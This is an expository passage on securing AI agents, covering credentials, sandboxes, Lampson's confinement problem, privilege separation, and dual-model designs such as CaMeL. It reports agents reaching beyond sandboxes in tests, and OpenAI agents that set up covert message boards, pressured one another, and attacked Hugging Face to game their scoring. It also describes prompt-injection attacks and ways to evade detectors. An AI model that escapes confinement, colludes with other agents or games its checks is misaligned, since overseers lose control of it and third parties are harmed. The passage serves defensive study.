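In an exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions from a colleague. One of the steps was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Keeping instructions apart from data would not have helped, because the instruction came from the authorised user and so didn't look suspicious. Anthropic comments that a human contractor would have done the same, and concludes that only limits outside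 the model could have stopped this, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing request.

### Reaching for credentials without an attacker

Anthropic has also measured how often its models take what they can reach when nobody tells them to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test, Siren, which gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something helpful outside it.

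*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait was a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task description might add urgency or ask the agent to search for something, but it never told the agent to leave the sandbox or authorised it to use anything outside. The flawed sandboxes ran inside a stronger one, so the agents couldn't affect real systems.

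Siren separates reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 family, reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of unauthorised use was only 0.6% to 1.6%. That rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

The fall in unauthorised use from 25.8% to 1.6% or less suggests that developers can train a model to show some of the restraint that older programs had because they couldn't understand what they read. Anthropic isn't sure what caused the improvement, though 杨 reports that its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have contributed. The result matters beyond the restricted Mythos models because the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude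 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These percentages could mislead in either direction. The scenarios were designed to be tempting and the models ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's products, so everyday use should produce fewer incidents per task. But a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In a separate set of behavioural audits, investigators found signs that this suspicion had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. There has also been at least one case outside Siren. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, and rates the incident as low severity.

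When the system prompt described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Much of the reaching therefore seems to have come from agents that nobody had told where the limits were. An agent on a developer's computer isn't told the limits for most files either. The permission bits are the only record of who may use those files, and they allow the agent to read them.

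### Credentials that the agent can use but not read

One remedy is to let the agent use a credential without seeing it. SSH has long had a helper program that holds the private key in memory and signs login requests for other programs without revealing the key to them. Similarly, an agent can send its requests to an online service through a separate program that adds the API key.

Anthropic does something like this in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and each session gets a token with reduced permissions, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's login. Keeping the credentials there protects them even if the agent understands everything it reads because, as Anthropic points out, credentials that never enter the agent's environment can't leak from it, whether the cause is the user, the model or an attacker.

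Hiding a key from an agent that can still use it stops the agent from stealing the key but not from misusing it. If the agent can have its login requests signed, it can log in to the server and delete files there. The protection then depends on what the credential permits. A token that can only read one mailbox is much safer than one that can also send mail and change the account's settings.

Tokens can also expire, so a stolen token that lasts an hour soon becomes useless. Expiry gives less protection against an agent that misuses its own token, because software can make thousands of requests in an hour. Long tasks also need new tokens, and if a program renews them automatically, the agent keeps its access until somebody notices a problem.

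A developer could also give the agent its own user account. Pirch and colleagues compare the language model to an untrusted user of an operating system, and on a Unix computer the agent could literally be one. The permission bits would then stop the agent from reading the developer's private key, just as they stop other users. The developer would have to grant access to each folder the agent needs. The agent could probably still read documents shared with everyone, so a separate account wouldn't protect the salary spreadsheet.

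Giving an assistant its own account may even make things worse in an office. An assistant that serves 50 employees through one account needs access to everything any of them might ask about, and could show one employee another's files, an example of the confused deputy problem. Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend.

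### Permissions for a single task

Ideally, an agent would start each task with only the permissions that the task requires. Suppose an administrator writes, "Find out why last night's backup failed and fix it." The agent needs to read the backup log. From the log, it might learn that the disk was full, a password had expired or somebody had renamed a folder, and each problem takes different permissions to fix. A list of permissions made in advance must either cover all of these problems or grow during the work.

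*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a translation problem. A request $N$ in ordinary language has to become a formal policy $P$ that a monitor can enforce, and the two should agree about every action in every situation the agent might reach:

$$\text{allow}_P(a, q) = \text{allow}_N(a, q) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and reachable state } q$$

A computer can work out the left side exactly, but the right side depends on what the administrator meant, so any automatic comparison of the two may be wrong. The paper divides the problem into three parts. Somebody has to define the terms that the request leaves vague, such as which data is sensitive and which sites are trusted. The request or the policy may have to be written in a restricted form to make the comparison reliable. The translator needs a known limit on how far the policy can differ from the request, even as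 the request changes. Existing systems usually have a language model write the policy and don't verify the result.

Even an imperfect policy can be much better than ambient authority. If a model writes the policy from the administrator's request before the agent reads anything else, hostile text in a file can't influence the policy, and ordinary code can then enforce it. Expanding the policy later is harder. The paper requires that outside content never expand the agent's permissions by itself, but in the backup example the reason for expanding them comes from the log, so the administrator has to approve the change. That approval may be a weak check, because Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

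A model can make the decision instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model assesses each action before it runs, which saves the user many interruptions. According to Anthropic, it blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands and catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so about one in six of those still gets through.

Some limits are also hard to state in terms the operating system can enforce. The kernel can stop an agent from opening a password file, but once the agent has read the password, the kernel can't ensure that the agent uses it only to repair the backup. A separate program could roughly enforce that limit by holding the password itself and using it only for connections to the backup server.

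Claude Cowork avoids much of the translation by having the user select a folder. As with the file chooser, selecting the folder grants access to it. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, readable and writable, or writable without permission to delete. The software must follow any links inside the folder before it checks a file's location, or a link could lead the agent outside the folder.

This works well for someone who wants a report written from a folder of notes. It works less well for a developer, because the project folder the agent needs often contains the `.env` file.

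## Sandboxes and process isolation

File permissions depend on the user, so every program a user starts gets the same access. A sandbox sets limits for one program instead. In *Application Sandboxing*, Krzyzanowski (2020) considers this useful for games from unknown developers and software from dubious sites. A developer could run a coding agent in a sandbox that contains the project folder but not the private key, although the developer owns both.

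### From separate memory to virtual machines

Sandboxes build on the separation between processes, which are running programs. The kernel gives each process its own memory, and the processor looks up every address the process uses in a table that only the kernel can change. A process can't reach another's memory unless the kernel has put that memory in its table. To do almost anything else, such as open a file or send data over the network, the process has to make a *system call*, which is a request to the kernel. Further layers restrict what the process can get through these calls.

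| Layer | What the program asks for | What checks the request | What the check refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace | a file, process or network device | the kernel | anything outside the program's own view |
| Control group | memory, processor time or new processes | the kernel | amounts above a set limit |
| System-call filter | any system call | the kernel | calls that the filter's rules forbid |
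| WebAssembly | memory, or a function of the host program | the software that runs the module | addresses out of range, functions the host didn't supply |
| Virtual machine | data from a virtual disk or network card | the hypervisor | disks and networks that nobody attached |

A *namespace* gives a group of processes what looks like their own copy of a system-wide resource. The Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for the file tree, network devices, process numbers and user numbers. If the developer's private key isn't in the agent's file tree, the kernel treats a request for it as if the file didn't exist. In a network namespace with no outside connection, the kernel has no route for sending the agent's data out. Containers, which companies use to run much of their server software, combine namespaces with control groups and usually a system-call filter.

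A system call filter checks the number that identifies each call and any numbers passed with it. When a program opens a file, one of these numbers is the memory address where the file's name begins, but the filter doesn't read the name stored there. It can therefore block all file opening but can't allow one file and refuse another. Namespaces or file permissions can restrict access to particular files.

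WebAssembly is a code format used in browsers and on some servers, where it runs inside another program, the host. A WebAssembly module can't make system calls. It has its own block of memory and whatever functions the host gives it, much like a program in a capability system.

A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. When a program inside it requests a file, that kernel reads the virtual disk, and the *hypervisor*, the software that runs the virtual machine from outside, gets the data from real storage. If the program takes control of the inner kernel, it still has to get past the hypervisor.

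### Checks built for hostile programs

Engineers designed sandboxes for programs that might try anything, whereas many of the boundaries in earlier sections were safe only because programs couldn't understand what they read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a kernel must safely handle any system call from a hostile process, and applies the same requirement to every interface that an agent can reach. An agent may learn from a manual where SSH keeps private keys, but it can't read them if its file tree doesn't include that folder. The kernel and the hypervisor are ordinary code, so persuasive text can't get an agent an exception to their rules.

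Sandboxes can have bugs, however. Anderson thought the supervisor he studied was far too big to analyse, and the Linux kernel is much bigger, at tens of millions of lines of code. A flaw in any part that a confined program can reach may let the program escape. Finding such flaws used to take rare skill and a lot of time, so few programs ever included a working way to escape. In practice, sandboxes have been reliable partly because flaws were difficult to find, even though they don't assume that a program is ignorant.

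### Using what the sandbox allows

A sandbox also leaves every permitted action open to misuse. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only listed hosts, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. According to Anthropic, an outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files there to an attacker's account on that service. The upload passed the destination check because the host was on the list.

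Anthropic fixed this by adding another check inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. It now treats each entry on the list as permission to use every function of that host, not just to connect to it. This resembles the problem with web allowlists, but here no listed host had to relay anything.

The coding agent Devin had a tool that made a test server reachable from the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how hostile text on a website got Devin to expose its entire file system with this tool. The attack didn't require escaping a sandbox, because Devin's developers had given it the tool.

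CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of an agent that was limited in which gym booking service it could call, but not in whose reservation it could act on.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. The customer can control which files the service reads. But the service may still pass the data to its owner, and while a wrong answer at least leaves evidence, a leak usually leaves none. Lampson called preventing such leaks the *confinement problem* and sorted the possible routes into three kinds:

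- *Storage channels* use something that the service can write and an outside program can read, such as a temporary file.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the owner is supposed to see, such as the bill for using the service. If the bill can come to any of 1,024 amounts, the service can encode 10 bits in the total.
- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. The service might alternate between heavy and light computing, for example, so that another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in speed.

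Later writers often count storage channels as covert too. Even a slow channel can matter, because at one bit per second a program could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under five minutes.

Fixing bugs doesn't necessarily close these channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. In one of Lampson's examples, the operating system stops one program from writing a file while another is reading it. A program that finds the file locked therefore learns one bit about what another program is doing.

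Lampson proposed that any program the service calls must itself be confined unless the customer trusts it, meaning the customer believes it won't leak the data or help a confined program leak it. He rejected the simpler rule of forbidding the service to call any other program as impractical, since even requests to the operating system can leak information. He also required that a confined program keep no information from one use to the next.

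For covert channels, the operating system could slow the service down or generate meaningless activity to hide the pattern. This can greatly reduce performance, so Lampson suggested that some customers might prefer to limit the rate of leakage and accept what remains. He doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

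In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found channels of this sort without being told to look. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but all their sandboxes could reach the same package service, which fetched software from the internet.

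Agents in earlier training runs had already misused this service. On 12 May, one left a note there for other agents, and two weeks later another got the service to send a request to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents made the service fail. OpenAI blocked one known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading the response hadn't understood that agents were using the service to communicate, and OpenAI resumed the tests.

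Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises the repair in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writing that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board. The research group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

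The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. From 13 to 19 July they also worked their way into OpenAI's research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the attack the next day.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR reports that the agents involved in the attack usually had a task that was impossible as set, so they looked for another way to pass. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI hadn't implemented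 the check they expected, so they gained nothing from the attack.

METR had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. It warns that those agents were often unreliable and that its data missed a small fraction of the activity. Its investigation stopped at 13 July, so the account of the later intrusion into OpenAI's cluster comes only from OpenAI.

The package service broke Lampson's rule that any program a confined program calls must itself be confined or trusted. OpenAI hadn't confined it, since it had internet access. OpenAI also couldn't trust it in Lampson's sense, because it sent out requests for the agents and kept what they wrote where others could read it. According to METR, permission to install packages was enough to leave messages, and the service's makers apparently never designed it to isolate its users from one another.

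The agents' ability to understand one another also mattered. In Lampson's examples, the sender and receiver need a code arranged in advance. OpenAI found that unauthorised contact often began when an agent left a note, usually as a memory aid for itself, and others noticed it. They could read it without any such code. Even before any deliberate contact, agents had seen traces of the packages that others were installing. An ordinary program would have ignored both the traces and the notes, so the separation between runs seems to have depended partly on programs being unable to understand what others left behind.

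Messages could also change an agent's behaviour. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. Green, quoted by Willison, warns that a shared mailbox or chat channel could link people's personal agents in the same way. Injected text could then hijack one agent and spread through it to the next. A sandbox around each agent wouldn't stop this if the agents are supposed to read and send messages.

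### Whether sandboxes can hold capable agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find flaws in whatever confines it. It cites Green's essay for this objection, though Green writes that he is mostly trying to referee other people's arguments.

Good evidence supports the objection. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but the agents still combined several previously unknown flaws in the package service. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a Trail of Bits experiment with GPT 5.6-Cyber. Trail of Bits concluded that an "off-the-shelf VM is not enough" to contain a modern agent with such skills, because the agent has too much software to attack. Even giving the VM a display added exploitable code.

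OpenAI had further trouble after the improvements it announced in August. Green reports that in September the company paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after an agent used the Domain Name System (DNS) to reach an outside chatbot.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the July incident shows a failure to apply known principles, not that containment can't work. It identifies three failures:

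- OpenAI blocked direct connections but let the package service make requests for the agents, so it lacked complete mediation.
- Access meant for fetching packages could be turned into access to any internet address, which violated least privilege.
- The service's shared storage linked runs that were supposed to be separate, which violated the rules on information flow.

This argument is persuasive for the package service. If OpenAI had given each run its own read-only copy of a fixed set of packages, with no internet connection behind it, the agents would probably have had no message board and found it much harder to get out. But an agent that needed a package outside that set would have been stuck.

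The reply is weaker where the policy is right but the software that enforces it has a flaw. The paper argues that explicit policies have an advantage over training because people can tighten them without losing earlier protections. If $A$ is the set of permitted actions and the new set $A'$ is a subset of it, then

$$a \notin A \;\Rightarrow\; a \notin A'$$

so anything the old policy refused, the new one refuses too. Training a model offers no such assurance, because it can improve one behaviour and spoil another. But the paper states this advantage on the condition that enforcement is correct, which is what the objection doubts. It also concedes that building and checking such systems is difficult, especially when they depend on large, general-purpose services.

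The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Trail of Bits tested an ordinary virtual machine and blamed how much code it exposed to the agent. That is a reason to remove the display and other unneeded devices, which least privilege also requires. A smaller interface has fewer flaws to find, and defenders can use capable models to search it first. OpenAI now uses its models to test its isolation continuously. But an agent needs only one usable way out, and nobody has shown that defenders will find the flaws before agents do.

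OpenAI is combining stronger isolation with other safeguards. It is building sandboxes that are more isolated, and network controls meant to prevent one compromised service from giving access to the internet by itself. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with the software and system prompt from ChatGPT. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it had improved those monitors with hindsight.

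### Sandboxes for coding agents

Most developers face this problem when a coding agent runs with all their permissions. Anthropic supplemented Claude Code's approval prompts with a sandbox that uses features of macOS and Linux. A sandboxed command can read files and can write inside the project folder, but the operating system blocks its network connections by default. Anthropic says this cut permission prompts by 84%.

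This design still gives an agent broad read access, so it could open the developer's private key unless something else prevents it. The network limit keeps the agent from sending the key out, and each host the developer permits weakens that protection.

The sandbox also restricts only the commands run inside it, and a privileged process outside decides for each command whether to apply it. Anthropic acknowledges that an injected instruction or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Anthropic received three reports of attacks that worked before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and ran a command that an attacker had put there; it now waits for the user's answer.

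Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because Cowork's users are less likely to understand a command well enough to approve it. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's control loop outside, though the code that the agent executes still runs inside. It also moved locally installed tool servers outside, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal security impact, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the executed code can use. The virtual machine no longer limits the tool servers, which Anthropic treats like any other software a user chooses to install.

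In Anthropic's experience, established hypervisors and system-call filters held up, and the failures came from components it had built itself. Forkast, a news site, reports that a flaw called SharedRoot allowed escapes from the virtual machine in local Cowork sessions. Consistent with Anthropic's experience, Forkast attributes such flaws to the custom code that connects agents to their surroundings. But OpenAI's weak point was a package service from another company, so using an outside component instead of writing one doesn't guarantee security.

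Some developers put an existing agent inside a separate sandbox, a type of product that Pirch and colleagues call a wrapper. They explain that adding security to a finished agent is difficult and error-prone. They tested one wrapper, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, alongside three other agents. In all four, trusted and untrusted text shared one context, and a sandbox around the agent does not separate them. They also found that running such agents safely took detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

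Isolation can also interfere with other defences. Companies often install software that monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. Anthropic reports that Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process whose contents it can't inspect. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Agents on a user's own computer also rarely meet Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container whose file system lasts for one session. But a coding agent on a user's computer needs the project folder to keep work from earlier sessions. If an injected instruction reaches a file there, or the agent's saved notes, the agent may read it again in the next session. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more context between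 sessions, and suggests checking that context with classifiers at start-up. Wiping the folder after each session would remove the instruction, but it would also delete the developer's work.

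## Splitting a program into privileged and unprivileged parts

A sandbox puts the same limits on everything inside it, which doesn't suit a program that needs high privileges for a few operations while the rest of its code handles untrusted input. *Privilege separation* divides such a program in two. A small part keeps the privileges, and a larger part reads the untrusted input and must request any privileged operation from the small part. Several agent designs copy this division, with a language model in one or both parts.

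### A monitor and a child process

The standard example is OpenSSH, a free version of the SSH login software. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split its server program. The server needs root's powers because it uses the machine's private key, checks passwords and starts sessions for any user. Before the split, the process that handled each connection kept those powers throughout, so one bug in the code that read network data could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

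After the split, each connection has two processes. The *monitor* runs as root and starts a child process, which confines itself to an empty directory, switches to an otherwise unused user ID and then handles all the network traffic. The child sends requests to the monitor over a private channel. Each request starts with its length and type number, and the monitor has a table of the types it will accept at each stage.

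| Stage | What the child may ask for | What the monitor returns |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up encryption | suitable numbers for the key exchange, once | the numbers, from a file the child can't open |
| Setting up encryption | a signature that proves the server's identity, once | the signature, but not the private key |
| Naming the user | whether this user may log in | yes or no |
| Logging in | whether a password or signature is right | yes or no |
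| After login | a terminal for the session | an open terminal |

If the child sends a request that isn't valid at its current stage, the monitor shuts down. The monitor also determines whether a login has succeeded, so the child can't bypass the check by reporting success. After a successful login, the monitor replaces the child with a new process that has only the user's permissions.

### What an intruder gains

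Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker has found a bug in the child and can make it do anything its user number allows. Before login, that is very little, because the child has no files to read and the operating system stops it from interfering with other processes. It can request the signature but can't copy the key. After login, the attacker controls a process with the permissions of a user they had already logged in as.

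The child can still open network connections, and another machine might trust it because of the server's address. It can also try to use up memory or processor time, or send malformed requests to look for a bug in the monitor. This is why the monitor accepts only a few types of request and checks each one strictly.

Provos and colleagues examined five flaws in OpenSSH or in code it relied on. Three could have given root privileges to someone who had not logged in, and two to an ordinary user. The split contains the damage from all five, including some discovered after the researchers wrote it. One flaw was in zlib, an outside compression library, so even a perfect review of OpenSSH's own code would have missed it.

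The researchers also counted lines of code, including the libraries. After the split, 17,589 lines (67.7%) ran without special privileges and 8,391 (32.3%) ran with them. The monitor itself took only 900 lines. If bugs are spread evenly, about two thirds of them no longer give an attacker extra privileges. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and bugs are probably not spread evenly, but the count shows how much less code needs the closest review. The slowdown was negligible, with an uncompressed login taking 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767.

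### Messages with a fixed form and a fixed effect

The split works because the monitor accepts only messages whose form and effect its programmers fixed in advance. If a request has type $k$ and contents $x$, and $P(s)$ is the set of types allowed at stage $s$, the monitor's rule is roughly

$$\text{accept } (k, x) \text{ only if } k \in P(s) \text{ and } x \text{ is well formed; then do } h_k(x)$$

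where $h_k$ is the piece of code written for that type of request. The contents can affect the result of $h_k$, but they can't select a different operation.

The contents may be free text, since a password can be any string, including an English sentence that asks for root privileges. The monitor checks whether the string is the right password and rejects it if it is wrong.

Suppose the monitor were a language model that took its requests in English. The child could persuade it to do something its designers never intended by sending a properly formed message, without exploiting a bug in the code that reads messages. Counting lines of code would no longer help either, because nobody can review a model's behaviour by reading the few lines that call it.

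The child, by contrast, could be a very capable language model, completely under an attacker's control, and still get no more from the monitor than the table allows. Privilege separation therefore still works when a component understands content, as long as that component is on the unprivileged side.

### Four agents with no division inside

Many agents that run on a user's own computer have no division between privileged and unprivileged parts. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) lists the parts of a typical agent, from the code that builds the prompt to the code that checks permissions, and finds that they all run with the same privileges. A fault in any part can therefore affect everything the agent can reach.

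Pirch and colleagues compare such agents with operating systems, part by part:

| In an agent | In an operating system |
|---|---|
| language model | untrusted user |
| runtime, the code around the model | kernel |
| tools | system calls |
| skills, which are add-on instructions and programs | programs |
| context | memory |
| files | disk storage |
| gateway for messages | network connection |
| timed tasks | scheduler |

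When a Unix user chains programs together, each program receives only what the previous one explicitly passes on. In the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, a shared context carries every tool's results into all later steps, so a hostile or faulty tool can influence those steps. The researchers suggest giving each tool call its own context containing only the data it needs, but none of the four agents did this.

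The agents' file checks had no more privilege than the code that processed input, as if OpenSSH's monitor ran inside the child process. An attacker who was allowed to message OpenClaw, the original agent of this type, could get it to rewrite parts of its own program and remove security measures. The agent ran without those measures after a restart.

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks, each up to three times, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. Some attacks didn't apply to every agent.

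| Agent | Main protections | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | basic policy checks and a security audit, but no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 |
| IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite | WebAssembly sandbox for some tools, four broad permissions, list of permitted web addresses | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot, a minimal version | core of under 6,000 lines, optional sandbox that the researchers switched on | 7 of 15 |
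| NemoClaw, a wrapper around OpenClaw | sandbox around the whole agent, network filter, credentials out of the agent's direct reach | 11 of 16 |

NemoClaw's results show most clearly how a boundary around a program differs from one inside it. Its sandbox stopped the agent from changing its own code or settings and from reading credentials on the host. But all five attacks that crossed between users, skills or the agent's memory succeeded, because they took place inside the sandbox. In one, a second user simply asked the agent for a secret that the first user had told it.

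Most of the tests used an open model, Qwen3.5. With GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked without changes, while six of the seven on IronClaw still did. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the model makes little difference to many of the attacks. The IronClaw results support this better than the OpenClaw results, although they didn't adapt the OpenClaw attacks to the stronger model, as a real attacker probably would.

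### Two models and a controller

The simplest way to restore a division is the dual-LLM pattern that FIDES builds on. Willison (2023) proposed it in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A *privileged* model takes the user's requests and can call tools, while a *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

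If the user asks for a summary of their latest e-mail, the privileged model receives only the names of the variables that hold the e-mail and the summary, and the controller shows the summary to the user. An attacker who uses the e-mail to take over the quarantined model can only make it write text into a variable. This leaves them in about the same position as an attacker who takes over OpenSSH's child process.

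Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only chooses from a fixed set of categories, the controller can verify that its answer is one of them and then show it to the privileged model. Any other output might contain a new injection, even after passing through several models, so the controller has to keep it hidden from the privileged model.

The user can still read the hidden text, however, and it might persuade them to copy private data to an attacker's website. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that shows untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

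### CaMeL's planner, reader and interpreter

The pattern also had a flaw that Willison hadn't noticed. Researchers at Google DeepMind found it, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address.

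The privileged model can plan the steps without reading the notes, and the quarantined model can extract the name and the address. But if an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The plan then runs as intended but sends the document to the wrong person. Hiding the address from the privileged model protects the choice of steps, but not the values those steps use.

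CaMeL adds a check on the values. Its planner, the privileged model, turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program can call a quarantined model to extract information from a text. A custom interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and applies a policy before each tool call. In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so the interpreter sends the document only if the address is already trusted or the user approves it.

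Here the monitor's job falls to the interpreter, which is conventional code running a program that the planner wrote before the notes were opened. The quarantined model has the easier task, so it could be a small model on the user's own computer, which would also keep the user's documents private from the company that runs the planner.

Someone has to write and maintain the policies, though, and the user has to decide every case the policies don't settle. Willison finds the design promising but is nervous about any system that requires ordinary people to think about security policies.

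### What the division costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks mentioned earlier. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. The adaptation may have lowered CaMeL's score, and the comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing system.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with and without its policy checks. With the checks on, it completed half as many tasks. So here too, much of the drop came from the checks on values, not just from keeping the planner away from untrusted text.

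Garby and colleagues also found two ways secrets can leak that CaMeL's record of where values came from doesn't capture. One is Denning's implicit flow. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. The other is in ordinary code outside the interpreter that starts another attempt after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

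These are bugs in the privileged part, like a flaw in OpenSSH's monitor, and better code can fix them. Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter and proved its security properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. An agent built on it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

The division is harder to maintain for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because each step normally depends on what the screen showed after the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what the agent might find. The best models kept up to 57% of their usual performance, given five tries at each task. But in an attack the paper calls branch steering, an attacker can make the screen look as though a particular branch applies, so that the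 agent follows steps the planner wrote for a different situation.

### A critic that doesn't read the page

Google's Chrome divides the program differently. In the design that Parker describes, the planner does read web pages, and Google assumes that a page might mislead it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planner proposes and can approve or veto it. The critic receives the user's goal and metadata describing the action, but not the unfiltered page. After a veto, it gives the planner feedback for another attempt. If the planner keeps failing, it can hand control back to the user.

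This arrangement is closer to OpenSSH than Willison's, because the part exposed to untrusted input makes requests and a protected part checks them. The planner can also adapt to what it finds on a page, which CaMeL's planner can't do once it has written its program.

The critic is still a language model, so it can make mistakes even when its input isn't misleading. It also has less information than the planner. If a false review leads the planner to choose a worse kettle, the critic receives a proposal to buy a kettle for a user who asked for one, and has no obvious reason to reject it.

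How well the separation holds depends on what the metadata can contain. Parker writes that a web page can't poison the critic "directly". A description containing only an action type, an origin and a price would give an attacker little room to influence the critic. If it also included text the planner had written, such as the body of a message, a page that controlled the planner might influence the critic through that text. Parker doesn't list the fields or report how often the critic makes mistakes. He presents the critic as one of several layers, along with limits on which sites the agent may use.

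### Inspecting text and then passing it on

A system can have two models with different privileges and still lack a narrow interface between them. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for WebMCP, a draft standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. A quarantined model without tools reads the descriptions of suspicious tools and the results they return. If it finds no injection, the system forwards the text to a privileged model, which can act on it.

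This worked well against a fixed set of attacks. Attacks hidden in tool descriptions succeeded 69 times out of 80 with no defence and never with the full system. For attacks hidden in tools' results, the number of successes fell from 42 to 2. The agents also completed about as many tasks as they did without any attacks.

The researchers then gave an attacker the quarantined model's instructions and let it see whether each attempt worked. The attacker got 15 of 16 attacks through, usually after one revision, by moving the persuasive part from the tool's description into its name. The name suggested a step that the task seemed to need, so the privileged model called the tool before the inspection had finished. Lee and colleagues propose checking tool names as well and delaying all calls until the inspection is complete.

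That would close this route, but the privileged model would still receive sentences written by strangers. The quarantined model in WebMCP-Phalanx acts as a detector, and Nasr and colleagues found with other detectors that an attacker who can keep trying tends to find wording that gets past. Fooling the quarantined model is enough to get the attacker's text to the privileged one, which Willison's pattern prevents even when the quarantined model is completely fooled.

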